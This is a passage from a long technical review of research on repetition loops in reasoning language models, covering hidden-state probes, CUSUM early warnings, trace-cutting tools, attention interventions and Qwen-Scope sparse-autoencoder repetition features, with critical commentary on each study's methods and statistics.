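The range of model sizes also affects the comparison. On AIME, the distilled Qwen models' looping rate fell most between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but LoopBench's distilled models start at 7 billion. From 7 to 32 billion, the declines were similar, from 49 to 37 per cent on AIME and from 45 to 36 per cent for statement loops on LoopBench.

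It is less clear why numerical loops increase with model size in Qwen3. A small model may abandon a 500-digit calculation early, while a larger one may follow the instruction and write digits long enough to fall into a loop. Duan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The absolute looping rates are not comparable between the studies. Duan and colleagues also used AIME 2025, where the distilled 7-billion-parameter model looped on five of 30 problems (about 17 per cent) at a temperature of 0.1. Pipis and colleagues measured 49 per cent for the same model on two years of AIME, but with greedy decoding, no repetition penalty and a different definition of a loop.

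### Hidden states once the wording repeats

For most of the internal analysis, Duan and colleagues used the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Qwen3-8B. They first measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one:

> H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two tokens with probabilities of 50 per cent each give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent give only about 0.08 bits. When the wording began to repeat, entropy fell towards zero and the score of the top token rose sharply. In traces without loops, both kept fluctuating. Ordinary models also become more confident as they repeat themselves, so falling entropy isn't evidence that reasoning loops are a different kind of failure.

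The second measurement concerns what Duan and colleagues call state collapse. They took a token that occurs once in each cycle, such as the "But" that opens a new paragraph, and compared its hidden state *h* in one cycle with its hidden state *h′* in the cycle before, layer by layer. One measure was the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

> cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (|h| |h′|)

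As the loop went on, the similarity between the two vectors rose to nearly 1 and the distance between them fell to nearly 0. The outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts converged in the same way.

Nearly identical text should produce nearly identical hidden states, whatever caused the loop. Theory supports this for the simpler case of a single repeated token. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that if two texts differ only in that one repeats its last token once more, the hidden states of their final tokens become arbitrarily close as the texts grow longer, though how a model encodes positions can change this. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's first attention layer can't distinguish a long run of one token from a single copy of it.

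Duan and colleagues compared loops only with normal passages. A simple control would be to paste the same paragraph into a prompt twenty times and make the same measurements. If the hidden states converged just as much, the collapse would be a property of repeated text rather than of circular reasoning.

Convergence may still help explain why loops last. If the state at the twentieth "But" is nearly identical to the state at the nineteenth, it contains little information about how many times the model has repeated the loop. A model that relies on this information to stop might therefore keep looping.

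The third result comes from classifiers trained to separate looping from normal text. For statement loops, Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states across each sentence, and for numerical loops they used each token's hidden state. In the distilled model, the linear classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time for numerical loops and 99.8 per cent for statement loops. In Qwen3-8B, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time for both. Two classifiers more flexible than the linear one did no better. Across ten other reasoning models, the accuracies ranged from 95.2 to 100 per cent.

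These figures are high, but the task is easy, because a program that compares strings could assign the same labels. Duan and colleagues also do not say whether they split the data into training and test sets. If sentences from the same loop were in both, the classifiers would have been tested on vectors nearly identical to those they were trained on, because the states converge. The high accuracy therefore shows that repetition can be detected from hidden states, which there was little reason to doubt.

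### The idea repeats before the words

To look for earlier signs, Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its hidden states in the last layer. They then used K-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, to sort the sentences of each trace into 200 clusters. They built a graph with the clusters as nodes and drew an arrow for each move from one sentence to the next. A trace should visit many clusters if it keeps making progress and cycle through a small set if it keeps returning to the same ideas.

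In the plotted looping traces, the sentences began to cycle regularly through the same few clusters while the wording was still changing. One of the distilled model's clusters contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Exact repetition came later, so a semantic loop turned into a verbatim one, as it did in the letter problem from AIME.

This is better evidence than the classifiers for a separate stage in reasoning loops, one that exact copying can't explain.

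The evidence, however, consists of a few plotted traces from two models. The method may also put two sentences that open with "Wait, maybe" in the same cluster because they sound alike, even if one raises a new idea. Some recurrence is inevitable, since a trace with 600 sentences and 200 clusters averages three sentences per cluster. The important evidence is the regular order in which the clusters recur, and a count of how often normal traces show a similar order would make the result more convincing.

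#### Prompts without a valid answer

A cluster from Qwen3-8B contained the sentence "This suggests that there is no solution, but the problem says there is one." Several of the problems printed in *Circular Reasoning* do in fact have no solution.

One problem is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is an obstacle, except the start and the goal. No path exists, because each move changes the sum by 1, so any path from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36 would have to pass through a point where the sum is 3, and all of those points are obstacles.

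Another impossible puzzle is a Tower of Hanoi in which disks 1 and 2 may each move only once. It can't be solved because moving two disks from one rod to another takes at least three moves. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model correctly wrote that a three-disk version couldn't be solved and that the whole problem might be impossible. But it then wrote that the task was to move 18 disks and that it might be "missing a key insight", and it repeated that paragraph until the output ended.

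A third problem places numbers on the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube. Opposite corners must sum to 34, which makes the total 272. But each of the eight cubic faces must sum to 68, and two opposite faces together contain all 16 corners, which makes the total 136.

Qwen3-32B found two consistent answers to a puzzle about twelve truth-tellers and liars. Both are correct, but the model assumed there was only one and kept concluding that it must have made a mistake.

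Duan and colleagues attribute statement loops to a "reasoning impasse", in which a model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. These examples fit that description well, but the prompt created the impasse. The correct answer was "no solution exists", so LoopBench partly measures whether a model will reject a faulty question. R1 had similar trouble with meaningless comparisons. The printed examples don't show how many of the 700 problems are faulty, and statement loops also occur on sound problems such as those from AIME.

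#### Attention to "But" and "Wait"

Duan and colleagues also examined words that often open a change of direction, such as "But", "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". They call these high-entropy tokens because models tend to be uncertain where they occur. They compared how common these words were, and what share of the attention they received, in 50 traces that looped and 50 that did not. They left out the first tokens of the text and the latest 128, which receive a lot of attention anyway.

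Both measures peaked just before the wording began to repeat. Duan and colleagues conclude from this that the reflective words take up too much of the model's attention and drive it into the loop.

The evidence is correlational, and the two measures are not independent. If "But" and "Wait" rise from 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens and the model attends to each one as much as before, their combined share of attention still doubles. Attention per token would be a better measure. Even if that also rose, the words might not cause the loops, because a model stuck on an impossible problem might write "But" more often and later begin to loop for the same reason. Blocking attention to these words and counting the loops would test the claim directly.

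Duan and colleagues attribute numerical loops to a different trigger. A long decimal expansion may contain runs of repeated digits, which fill the recent text and give the model a pattern to continue. This explanation does not depend on reflection and applies equally to base models.

### Attention to the first and latest tokens

To explain why a loop continues, Duan and colleagues plotted the models' attention to each earlier position. The plot was V-shaped, with high attention to the first few tokens and the latest tokens, and low attention to those in between. Many models attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they contain, and researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

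The V shape is normal, and earlier work had already found it. But once a loop has started, the latest tokens are all repeats, so a model that relies on them has little else to continue from. Attention to the repeated text also increased as the loop went on. Xu, Wu and colleagues similarly found that attention concentrated on the repeated tail in their LoopGuard tests.

If this account is right, reasoning loops persist because of a feature of attention that ordinary language models also have, which undermines the claim that these loops are a distinct failure. The account also doesn't explain how a model repeats a 300-token paragraph. Attention to the last 128 tokens can't supply the next word, because the text to copy is further back. An induction head could find it there, but Duan and colleagues did not test individual heads or switch any off.

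A later study, *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did change the attention. It tracked how attention divides between the prompt and the generated text, and how similarly the model treats tokens that occur in both. A classifier used these measurements to label traces as direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection or persistent looping, and its accuracy averaged 89.8 per cent across five models. One of its three inputs was the number of tokens written so far. Loops tend to be long, so some of that accuracy probably comes from length rather than attention.

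When the classifier detected excessive reflection or a loop, the software shifted attention in selected layers back towards the pattern of normal traces. It adjusted the balance of attention between prompt and output, and reduced attention to words that were getting more in the output than in the prompt. Loop rates fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and performance on ordinary tasks was largely unchanged.

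This is stronger evidence that attention affects looping than any of the LoopBench plots. But the intervention reduces attention to all repeated words, so it would also weaken ordinary copying, and it does not show that "But" and "Wait" have a special role.

### An early warning from hidden states

Duan and colleagues then used the linear classifier to predict statement loops before the wording repeats. For each new sentence *i*, it computes a score from the sentence's average hidden state *hᵢ* in the last layer:

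> xᵢ = wᵀhᵢ + b

A score above zero means that the sentence resembles text from a loop. Single scores are noisy, so Duan and colleagues add them up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

> Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here *r* is the average score of normal text. The sum grows when scores are above *r*, and it can't fall below zero, so a long normal stretch doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for *p* sentences in a row.

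Suppose that *r* is −1, the threshold is 5 and *p* is 3. With invented scores, a trace might develop like this:

| Sentence | Score xᵢ | xᵢ − r | Sum Sᵢ | Sentences in a row above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2 |
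| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 3 |

The alarm goes off at sentence 8. If *p* were 1, it would go off at sentence 6, but a single odd sentence could then cause a false alarm. For example, a score of 5 after sentence 3 would lift the sum to 6. If the next score were −3, the sum would drop to 4, and with *p* at 3 the alarm would not go off.

Duan and colleagues tested eight models on LoopBench with greedy decoding, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. They set *p* between 3 and 5, depending on the model. The method gave a warning before the first repeat in 64 to 76 per cent of looping traces, and a false alarm in 24 to 34 per cent of normal ones. The successful warnings came roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or 37 to 51 sentences, before the repetition. With *p* at 1, the method caught 72 to 86 per cent of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40 and 62 per cent of normal traces.

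Predicting a loop is thus much less reliable than detecting text that already repeats, which the same kind of classifier does with 99 per cent accuracy. Some of the successful predictions may also be luck, because any alarm before the first repeat counts as early, even if it comes thousands of tokens too soon. If about 30 per cent of normal traces set off false alarms, a similar share of looping traces might set off the alarm by chance, which would also lengthen the average lead. But chance can't explain the whole gap between, for example, 76 per cent of looping traces and 28 per cent of normal ones in the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, so the hidden states do contain some advance information.

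That information may be little more than the number of reflective words. The classifier learned from sentences in statement loops, which often begin with "But" or "Wait", and these words become common before the wording repeats. Counting them would be a useful baseline. Xie and colleagues trained a related classifier on the hidden states at paragraph breaks.

The number of false alarms is also surprisingly high. Duan and colleagues calibrated each model on 50 normal traces and set the threshold 20 to 50 per cent above the maximum sum they observed. If this was the highest value in any of the 50 traces, a new normal trace of the same kind should exceed that maximum only about one time in 51. Either the test traces differed from the calibration traces, perhaps in length, or the maximum was calculated differently, for instance as an average of each trace's peak.

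The choice of *r* may contribute. Because *r* equals the average score of normal text, xᵢ − *r* averages zero on such text, and the sum drifts up and down at random. The longer a normal trace runs, the higher the sum is likely to climb by chance. CUSUM users commonly set *r* between the normal and abnormal averages, so that the sum tends to fall back to zero in normal text.

False alarms would be a serious problem where loops are rare. On SuperGPQA, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model produced statement loops in 6 per cent of responses. If detection worked as it did for this model on LoopBench, flagging 74 per cent of responses with loops and 24 per cent of those without, 1,000 responses would produce about 44 correct warnings and 226 false ones.

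The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. When they inserted it after three repetitions of a statement loop, 58 to 82 per cent of traces closed within about 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. When they inserted it after an early warning, 66 to 88 per cent did. The improvement was 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four traces out of 50 for each model.

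One new sentence was enough to end the reasoning in most of these traces, although Duan and colleagues describe loops as nearly inescapable. They recorded only whether the reasoning ended, not whether the answer was right. The only right answer to the impossible problems would have been that they have no solution.

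## A probe on paragraph breaks that cuts off repetitive traces

Stopping a loop only helps the user if the model then gives the right answer. *Circular Reasoning* recorded whether traces ended after a warning, whereas Xie and colleagues also scored the answers. Their tool, WordSaladChopper, checks for repetition at every paragraph break, cuts the trace when it finds some, and has the model continue from the cut. They use "word salad" to mean verbatim loops, repeats with slight changes, and endless lists of cases. They tested it on three models distilled from R1: two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

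### Labels for training the probe

Xie and colleagues split each trace into chunks at its blank lines. On MATH-500, a chunk averages about 32 tokens. A small embedding model turns each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning. A chunk counts as repetitive if its similarity to any earlier chunk is at least 0.99, which allows only very small changes. In the pen example, a second "But the question sets no limit" would count, but the doubts about the special offer probably would not, because each is worded differently. Harmless repeats also count, such as an equation that the model restates before using it.

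To train the probe, Xie and colleagues collected each model's traces on 1,000 competition-style questions. They labelled the chunks as before, but compared each one only with the 100 before it. Then they found the first run of repetitive chunks, called its start the chopping point, and relabelled the whole trace. Every chunk before that point became normal, and every chunk from there on became repetitive, whatever it contained. If a run of two is enough, the labels might change like this, with 1 for repetitive:

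> Before: 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1
>
> After: 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1

The eighth and ninth chunks contain new text but now count as repetitive. Xie and colleagues argue that generation might as well stop at the chopping point, which makes sense if the model never recovers.

The probe is a linear classifier that reads the last-layer hidden state of the blank-line token at the end of each chunk. This token is common and has almost no meaning of its own, unlike a word such as "Wait", whose meaning would affect the hidden state. Attention can still carry information about the preceding text into that state.

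### How much of the text repeats

Depending on the model and benchmark, between 24 and 88 per cent of chunks were repetitive with greedy decoding, and between 8 and 42 per cent at a temperature of 0.6. The 1.5-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond had the highest share in both settings. Because these are shares of chunks rather than responses, a few endless traces can account for much of the total.

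In that model's greedy GPQA traces, 88 per cent of the chunks but only 63 per cent of the tokens were repetitive, so the repeated chunks were shorter on average than the others.

### How accurate the probe is

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on benchmarks that Xie and colleagues did not use for training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen repetitive chunk gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

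| Measure and temperature | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, greedy | 92.72 | 92.31 | 89.77 | 93.52 |
| AUROC, greedy | 98.63 | 95.95 | 95.84 | 97.89 |
| Accuracy, 0.6 | 91.42 | 88.14 | 77.96 | 93.80 |
| AUROC, 0.6 | 96.22 | 95.26 | 80.15 | 96.96 |

The weak result on AIME25 at 0.6 may come from the labels. In those traces, only 14 per cent of the chunks after the chopping point repeated earlier text. If Xie and colleagues scored the probe against the relabelled chunks, its score fell whenever it correctly classified one of those chunks as new reasoning.

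A probe for Qwen3-8B was right 78 to 88 per cent of the time. The linear classifier in *Circular Reasoning* reached 99.8 per cent on the same model, but it only had to separate clear loops from normal text.

Xie and colleagues also show how the probe's score changes within one trace. The 7-billion model was adding 6,270 and 3,737. The correct sum is 10,007, but the model kept getting 9,997 when it added step by step. At chunk 209 it wrote "But when I added step-by-step, I got 9997", and the probe's score was practically zero. A near-copy at chunk 255 scored 0.00004, and another sentence about 9,997 at chunk 430 scored 1.000. The probe evidently responds to more than the current sentence. But its training labels were always 0 early in a looping trace and 1 late, so it may partly have learned to detect late positions. Scores from equally long traces without loops would help to rule this out.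 The probe can also be slow, since the model had been returning to the same discrepancy for at least 46 chunks before the score moved much.

A prediction takes about 5 milliseconds, which adds at most an estimated 0.4 per cent to the running time of the 7-billion-parameter model. Xie and colleagues consider the embedding model too slow for live use because it must compare each new chunk with all the earlier ones. But software could store the earlier vectors and compute only one new vector per chunk, and the 7-billion model takes about 1.25 seconds to write a chunk. A live comparison with such a text-only detector would show whether reading hidden states has any advantage.

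### Cutting the trace and restarting

During generation, a chunk counts as repetitive if the probe gives it a probability above 50 per cent. The tool cuts the trace after two such chunks in a row, or after five if they are shorter than ten tokens. In the published pseudocode, a short repetitive chunk also resets the count of long ones, so a loop that alternates between short and long chunks would never trigger a cut.

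The tool removes the last chunk and adds a sentence written as if the model had produced it: "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." The model then gets 4,000 more tokens, or 8,000 for the Qwen models on AIME25. An illustration in the published version uses a different sentence, about a "clear and confident mindset". There, the model has been repeatedly reconsidering a carbonyl group in a chemistry question. After the cut, it compares the options again and picks A.

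The restart is needed to preserve accuracy. When Xie and colleagues cut the 7-billion-parameter model's traces without restarting, at a temperature of 0.6, accuracy fell from 89.76 to 78.24 per cent on GSM8K, from 90.80 to 83.20 on MATH-500 and from 37.92 to 29.17 on AIME25. It barely changed on GPQA-Diamond, from 43.43 to 42.93. Restarting recovered nearly all the loss, with scores of 89.69, 89.60, 37.92 and 43.43 per cent respectively.

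The next table shows the main results, with the average output length and the percentage of correct answers before and after using the tool. Xie and colleagues left out AIME25 under greedy decoding because a single pass over 30 problems is too noisy. Some final scores for the 7-billion-parameter model differ slightly from those above, even though the setting is the same.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens, greedy | Correct, greedy | Tokens, 0.6 | Correct, 0.6 |
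|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 1,904 → 1,082 | 82.03 → 82.64 | 1,012 → 818 | 82.56 → 83.02 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 8,126 → 4,253 | 72.20 → 72.60 | 4,485 → 4,065 | 81.60 → 80.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, AIME25 | – | – | 16,462 → 13,591 | 21.67 → 21.67 |
| Qwen-1.5B, GPQA | 23,449 → 10,004 | 32.83 → 31.82 | 7,790 → 5,708 | 35.86 → 35.35 |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 758 → 567 | 89.99 → 90.45 | 565 → 545 | 89.76 → 89.99 |
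| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 4,925 → 3,399 | 87.60 → 86.80 | 3,597 → 3,215 | 90.80 → 90.40 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME25 | – | – | 15,305 → 12,239 | 37.92 → 36.25 |
| Qwen-7B, GPQA | 12,974 → 6,027 | 44.95 → 42.42 | 6,201 → 5,345 | 43.43 → 43.43 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 894 → 667 | 85.60 → 85.67 | 650 → 650 | 85.75 → 85.67 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 5,556 → 3,684 | 79.20 → 80.40 | 3,899 → 3,641 | 83.60 → 83.80 |
| Llama-8B, AIME25 | – | – | 14,358 → 13,768 | 28.75 → 29.16 |
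| Llama-8B, GPQA | 11,969 → 7,292 | 38.89 → 38.89 | 7,061 → 6,604 | 44.44 → 44.44 |

The tool shortened the output by 25 to 57 per cent with greedy decoding and by 0 to 27 per cent at a temperature of 0.6. Accuracy changed little in both cases. The largest loss was 2.53 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, which amounts to five of the 198 questions. The same model lost 0.80 points on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, although Xie and colleagues report this as a gain of 0.20.

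The tool shortens output most under greedy decoding, which DeepSeek advises against, and raising the temperature alone shortens it about as much. On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding and the tool averaged 10,004 tokens and got 31.82 per cent right. At a temperature of 0.6 without the tool, it averaged 7,790 tokens and got 35.86 per cent right. On MATH-500, greedy output with the tool was slightly shorter than output at 0.6 without it, but accuracy was 9 points lower. The tool is therefore most useful to someone who has to use greedy decoding. At the recommended temperature it shortens output only modestly, though for the 7-billion-parameter model it avoids the large losses of accuracy that some sampling penalties caused.

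Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some traces fall back into a loop after the restart, where only the smaller token limit stops them.

### Whether a model gets out by itself

Xie and colleagues write that a model is "unlikely to get out" once repetition begins. Their figures support this for greedy decoding, but much less for a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the percentage of chunks after the chopping point that were repetitive by the original definition.

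| Model and temperature | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, greedy | 98.00 | 94.91 | 99.05 | 96.93 |
| Qwen-7B, greedy | 98.30 | 89.63 | 81.82 | 95.63 |
| Qwen-1.5B, 0.6 | 97.21 | 51.35 | 60.07 | 93.92 |
| Qwen-7B, 0.6 | 77.32 | 21.80 | 13.79 | 42.81 |

At 0.6, most of the text that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after the chopping point was new on three of the four benchmarks. The smaller model still got stuck on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. The figures don't show how many traces recovered, since a share of 50 per cent could mean that half the traces looped to the end and the other half hardly repeated anything.

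The scores for cutting without a restart are further evidence that models recover. On GSM8K, cutting lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11.5 points, or about 152 of 1,319 problems. The model had answered those problems correctly without the cut, so it cannot have been stuck in a loop on them. The tool saved only 3.5 per cent of the tokens, so many of these cuts probably came near the end of the output. The published algorithm also keeps checking after the reasoning trace has closed, so it may have cut final answers that restated the reasoning.

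The difference between the temperatures has a simple mathematical explanation, which Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, work out for verbatim loops. If *Qⱼ* is the probability that the model completes cycle *j* of the loop, the probability that the loop lasts for *m* more cycles is

> Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

With greedy decoding, every factor is 1 as long as the repeated token ranks first at each step. Plain random sampling keeps every factor below 1, and if each were 0.95, the loop would have an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 more cycles. But self-reinforcement pushes the factors towards 1, and top-p can make them exactly 1 by discarding every alternative. Chen and Wang pasted up to 200 copies of a passage into the input of eleven models, including the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With top-p at 90 per cent, 71 to 100 per cent of the passages, depending on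 the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies, compared with none under plain sampling.

This is consistent with the recoveries at 0.6. A couple of similar chunks in a row is much weaker evidence that a trace is stuck than 190 copies of the same sentence, and a tool that cuts at the first sign of repetition will also interrupt traces that were about to move on.

Endless lists are harder to judge. On one MATH-500 problem, a model tried one value of *k* after another until the tool stopped it at chunk 318. Each case was new, and some problems require checking every case. Neither the wording nor the probe's score can show whether the next value would have been the solution.

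### Forcing the trace to close

The software could insert the token that closes the trace and make the model answer, instead of restarting the reasoning. Xie and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning after an inserted closing token and then write a second one themselves.

They tested four models on five benchmarks with two existing methods for ending traces early, neither of which checks for loops. DEER stops when the model is confident of a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops when several trial answers agree. The second closing token appeared in only 1 to 3 per cent of responses from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Qwen3-14B. It appeared in 16 per cent with DEER and 28 per cent with DynaSoR for the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in 34 per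 cent with DEER and 23 per cent with DynaSoR for QwQ-32B. The second token never appeared when a model had closed the trace by itself.

The text before the second token looks like ordinary reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model's affected AIME 2024 responses with DEER, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens and a median of 22 occurrences of "Wait". The text after the second token had a median length of 463 tokens and a median of zero occurrences. The model tended to write more before closing again when the early exit had removed more of the original trace.

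Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens paid too little attention to the inserted one. To test this, they added a constant α to its attention score in every head while the model was answering:

> s′ = s + α

With α at 4, this multiplies the token's weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55. In the 14-billion-parameter model with DEER, the rate of second closing tokens fell from 16.3 to 3.8 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens. Adding the same constant to the opening token, or to the token ten places before the inserted one, had no clear effect. Together, these results are good evidence that attention to the closing token helps end the reasoning.

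The intervention reduced accuracy from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent among the MATH-500 responses that had originally continued, so the extra reasoning had often been useful. It also worked less well in QwQ-32B, which wrote another closing token in 60 per cent of responses even when given an empty reasoning trace. This suggests that the model learned the behaviour in training.

Two simpler methods worked about as well in the 14-billion model. Inserting the closing token twice lowered the rate to 4.4 per cent, and preceding the token with a phrase that announces the answer lowered it to 0.1 per cent. Neither method reduced accuracy. Forbidding the second token made answers longer and less accurate. A looping trace might be even harder to close, because attention concentrates on the repeated text, but Koh and colleagues did not study loops.

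### A monitor for an agent's steps

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, also use a probe to decide when to intervene, but their evidence is much weaker. They trained it on hidden states from layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B, averaged over the last ten tokens of each step in a longer task. The probe is meant to recognise steps that loop, drift off the subject or get stuck. When it detects one, the software adds guidance to the model's input.

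The best result was a cross-validated AUROC of 84.0 per cent on 35 examples, ten of them degraded. Gemma itself had labelled the examples. The probe separated the training examples perfectly at all four layers tested, but this is weak evidence when each example has 2,560 numbers. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the AUROC.

A later run, used to test the guidance on six tasks, had only three degraded examples, too few to calculate a valid AUROC. The average effect on quality, as judged by Gemma, was 0.471 standard deviations. Most of this comes from one task, the liar paradox, which had an effect of 2.04, while the other five average about 0.16. Khan and Khan fairly call their work a feasibility study.

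### What "self-aware" means here

Xie and colleagues describe models as "self-aware" when they are trapped in a loop, because a linear probe can detect the loop from a hidden state. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. It calls this kind of introspection operational because it depends on what a probe can extract, not on what the model reports.

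A probe can also detect repetition in text that the model didn't write. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) gave four models reasoning traces written by another model, Qwen3.5-Plus. A small nonlinear probe on the last token's hidden state recognised repetitive traces with 83.5 to 89.5 per cent accuracy, using labels from GPT-5.4. The hidden states represented a property of the text rather than of the model reading it, and the same may be true when a model reads its own output.

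Even when a probe can read a model's state, the model may not be able to report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed a model nine sentences, altered its hidden states at one of them, and asked which one it was. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. The experiment used artificial changes rather than loops, but it shows that a probe can be much more accurate than the model's own answers. Xie and colleagues did not ask their models whether they were repeating themselves.

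The model may still use the information without being able to report it, though not necessarily to stop the loop. Hiraoka and Inui proposed that, in ordinary models, some neurons detect a repeated pattern and others make the model reproduce it. A signal that the text is repetitive could therefore help keep the loop going. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states during a loop would test this, but Xie and colleagues only read the states.

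## Repetition features in Qwen3 and their use in training

Alibaba's Qwen team has tested whether internal signals of repetition help keep a loop going, using sparse autoencoder features instead of a probe. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The team used Qwen-Scope to find features that become active during endless repetition, and then to train models that loop less. The team also found that the same features are active when a user asks the model to repeat something, which is relevant to whether loops have a mechanism of their own.

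### The same word early and late in a loop

The team collected responses in which a model had fallen into endless repetition without any steering. For each repeated token, it compared the activation of every feature at two points:

> change = activation at the last occurrence − activation at the first occurrence

The features with the largest increases became the "repetition features".

Comparing a token with itself removes differences that come from the token's identity. In the loop "But the question sets no limit" from the pen example, a feature that responds to limits and restrictions might have an activation of 8 at both the first and the fortieth "limit", so its change is zero. If the team had compared "limit" with some other word from before the loop, this feature would have shown a large increase unrelated to repetition. A feature that goes from 0 to 12 between the same two occurrences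 of "limit" must be responding to the context.

A feature that merely tracks position in the text would also pass the test, because the last occurrence comes later. The team's activation curves make this explanation unlikely. In a looping response from Qwen3-8B, a repetition feature's activation rose sharply around the point where the repetition began and stayed high. In a response without a loop, it stayed near zero throughout, whereas a position feature would have risen in both.

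The team had expected the features' activations to grow steadily as a loop continued, as the probability of a repeated sentence does. The published curve, which covers only one feature in one loop, looks more like an on-off switch. This suggests that the feature tracks whether the model is copying rather than how many times it has copied.

The method also favours features that matter late in a loop, because a feature that helped to start the loop and then became inactive would show little or no increase. The team did not report whether the repetition features rise before the first repeated token. It did report this for unexpected switches to Chinese in the middle of a response, where the feature for Chinese rose gradually over the tokens before the first Chinese one in all five models tested. The same measurement for repetition would show whether the repetition features give any advance warning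 of a loop.

### Turning the features up and down

The team then steered Qwen3-8B with the repetition feature. Adding it to the hidden states made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing it in responses prone to repetition reduced the repetition. The team concludes that the features help cause endless repetition.

Amplification alone would be weak evidence, since Hiraoka and Inui also got many loops by boosting random neurons. The Qwen team doesn't describe using a random direction as a control for its steering tests, although it ran a comparable check for language switching, where removing the feature for an irrelevant language had almost no effect. Still, if steering merely disturbed the model, it would be unlikely to cause loops in one direction and stop them in the other.

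*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* describes a search that ran in the opposite order. It boosted features one at a time and kept those that gave the output a repetition score of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, boosting all the selected features raised the average score on questions that ask for lists from 0.28 to 0.62. Boosting the same number of other features raised it only to 0.29, but those features had been left out of the selection because they scored below 0.4 when boosted, so this control is not fully independent. Switching off the selected features is a fairer test, and it lowered the score to 0.19.

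Many of the features that search repeatedly found concerned names, times or mathematics. Boosting a feature for names may make a model repeat a name even if the feature plays no part in ordinary loops. The Qwen team avoided this problem by starting from natural loops.

### Copying on request

Qwen3-8B's repetition features were highly active in two examples of useful repetition. In the first, a user asks whether people use time to buy money and tells the model to repeat the whole request before answering. In the second, the model works through a multiple-choice question about the history of public relations and copies out each option before discussing it. These examples contradicted the Qwen team's assumption that useful repetition would involve different features from endless repetition because one is normal behaviour and the other is a breakdown.

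Neither text contains a loop. The model copies each passage only once, so the features seem to respond to copying from earlier text in general. Induction heads do this kind of copying in ordinary models, but the team did not trace what activates the features, so any connection to induction heads is only an inference.

If the same features are active in both cases, their activity alone can't explain why one kind of repetition ends and the other does not. One possible difference is what follows the original text. The user's request is followed by a marker that ends the user's turn, so a circuit that copies whatever came next soon has nothing left to copy, whereas in a verbatim loop each copy leads into the start of another.

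This evidence is only two examples, and the team did not compare typical activation levels in loops with those in requested copying. If the levels were much higher in loops, a threshold might still separate the two.

The autoencoders' training data is another reason for caution. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on 500 million tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of features and learns the ones that best reconstruct the hidden states it is trained on. Quotations and repeated phrases are common in ordinary text, while endless loops are presumably rare, so a separate feature for loops would have improved reconstruction very little. A model could have a direction specific to reasoning loops that these autoencoders did not learn.

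### Why the team did not train the features away

For language switching, the team had trained models to suppress the features responsible. It added a penalty to the usual training loss:

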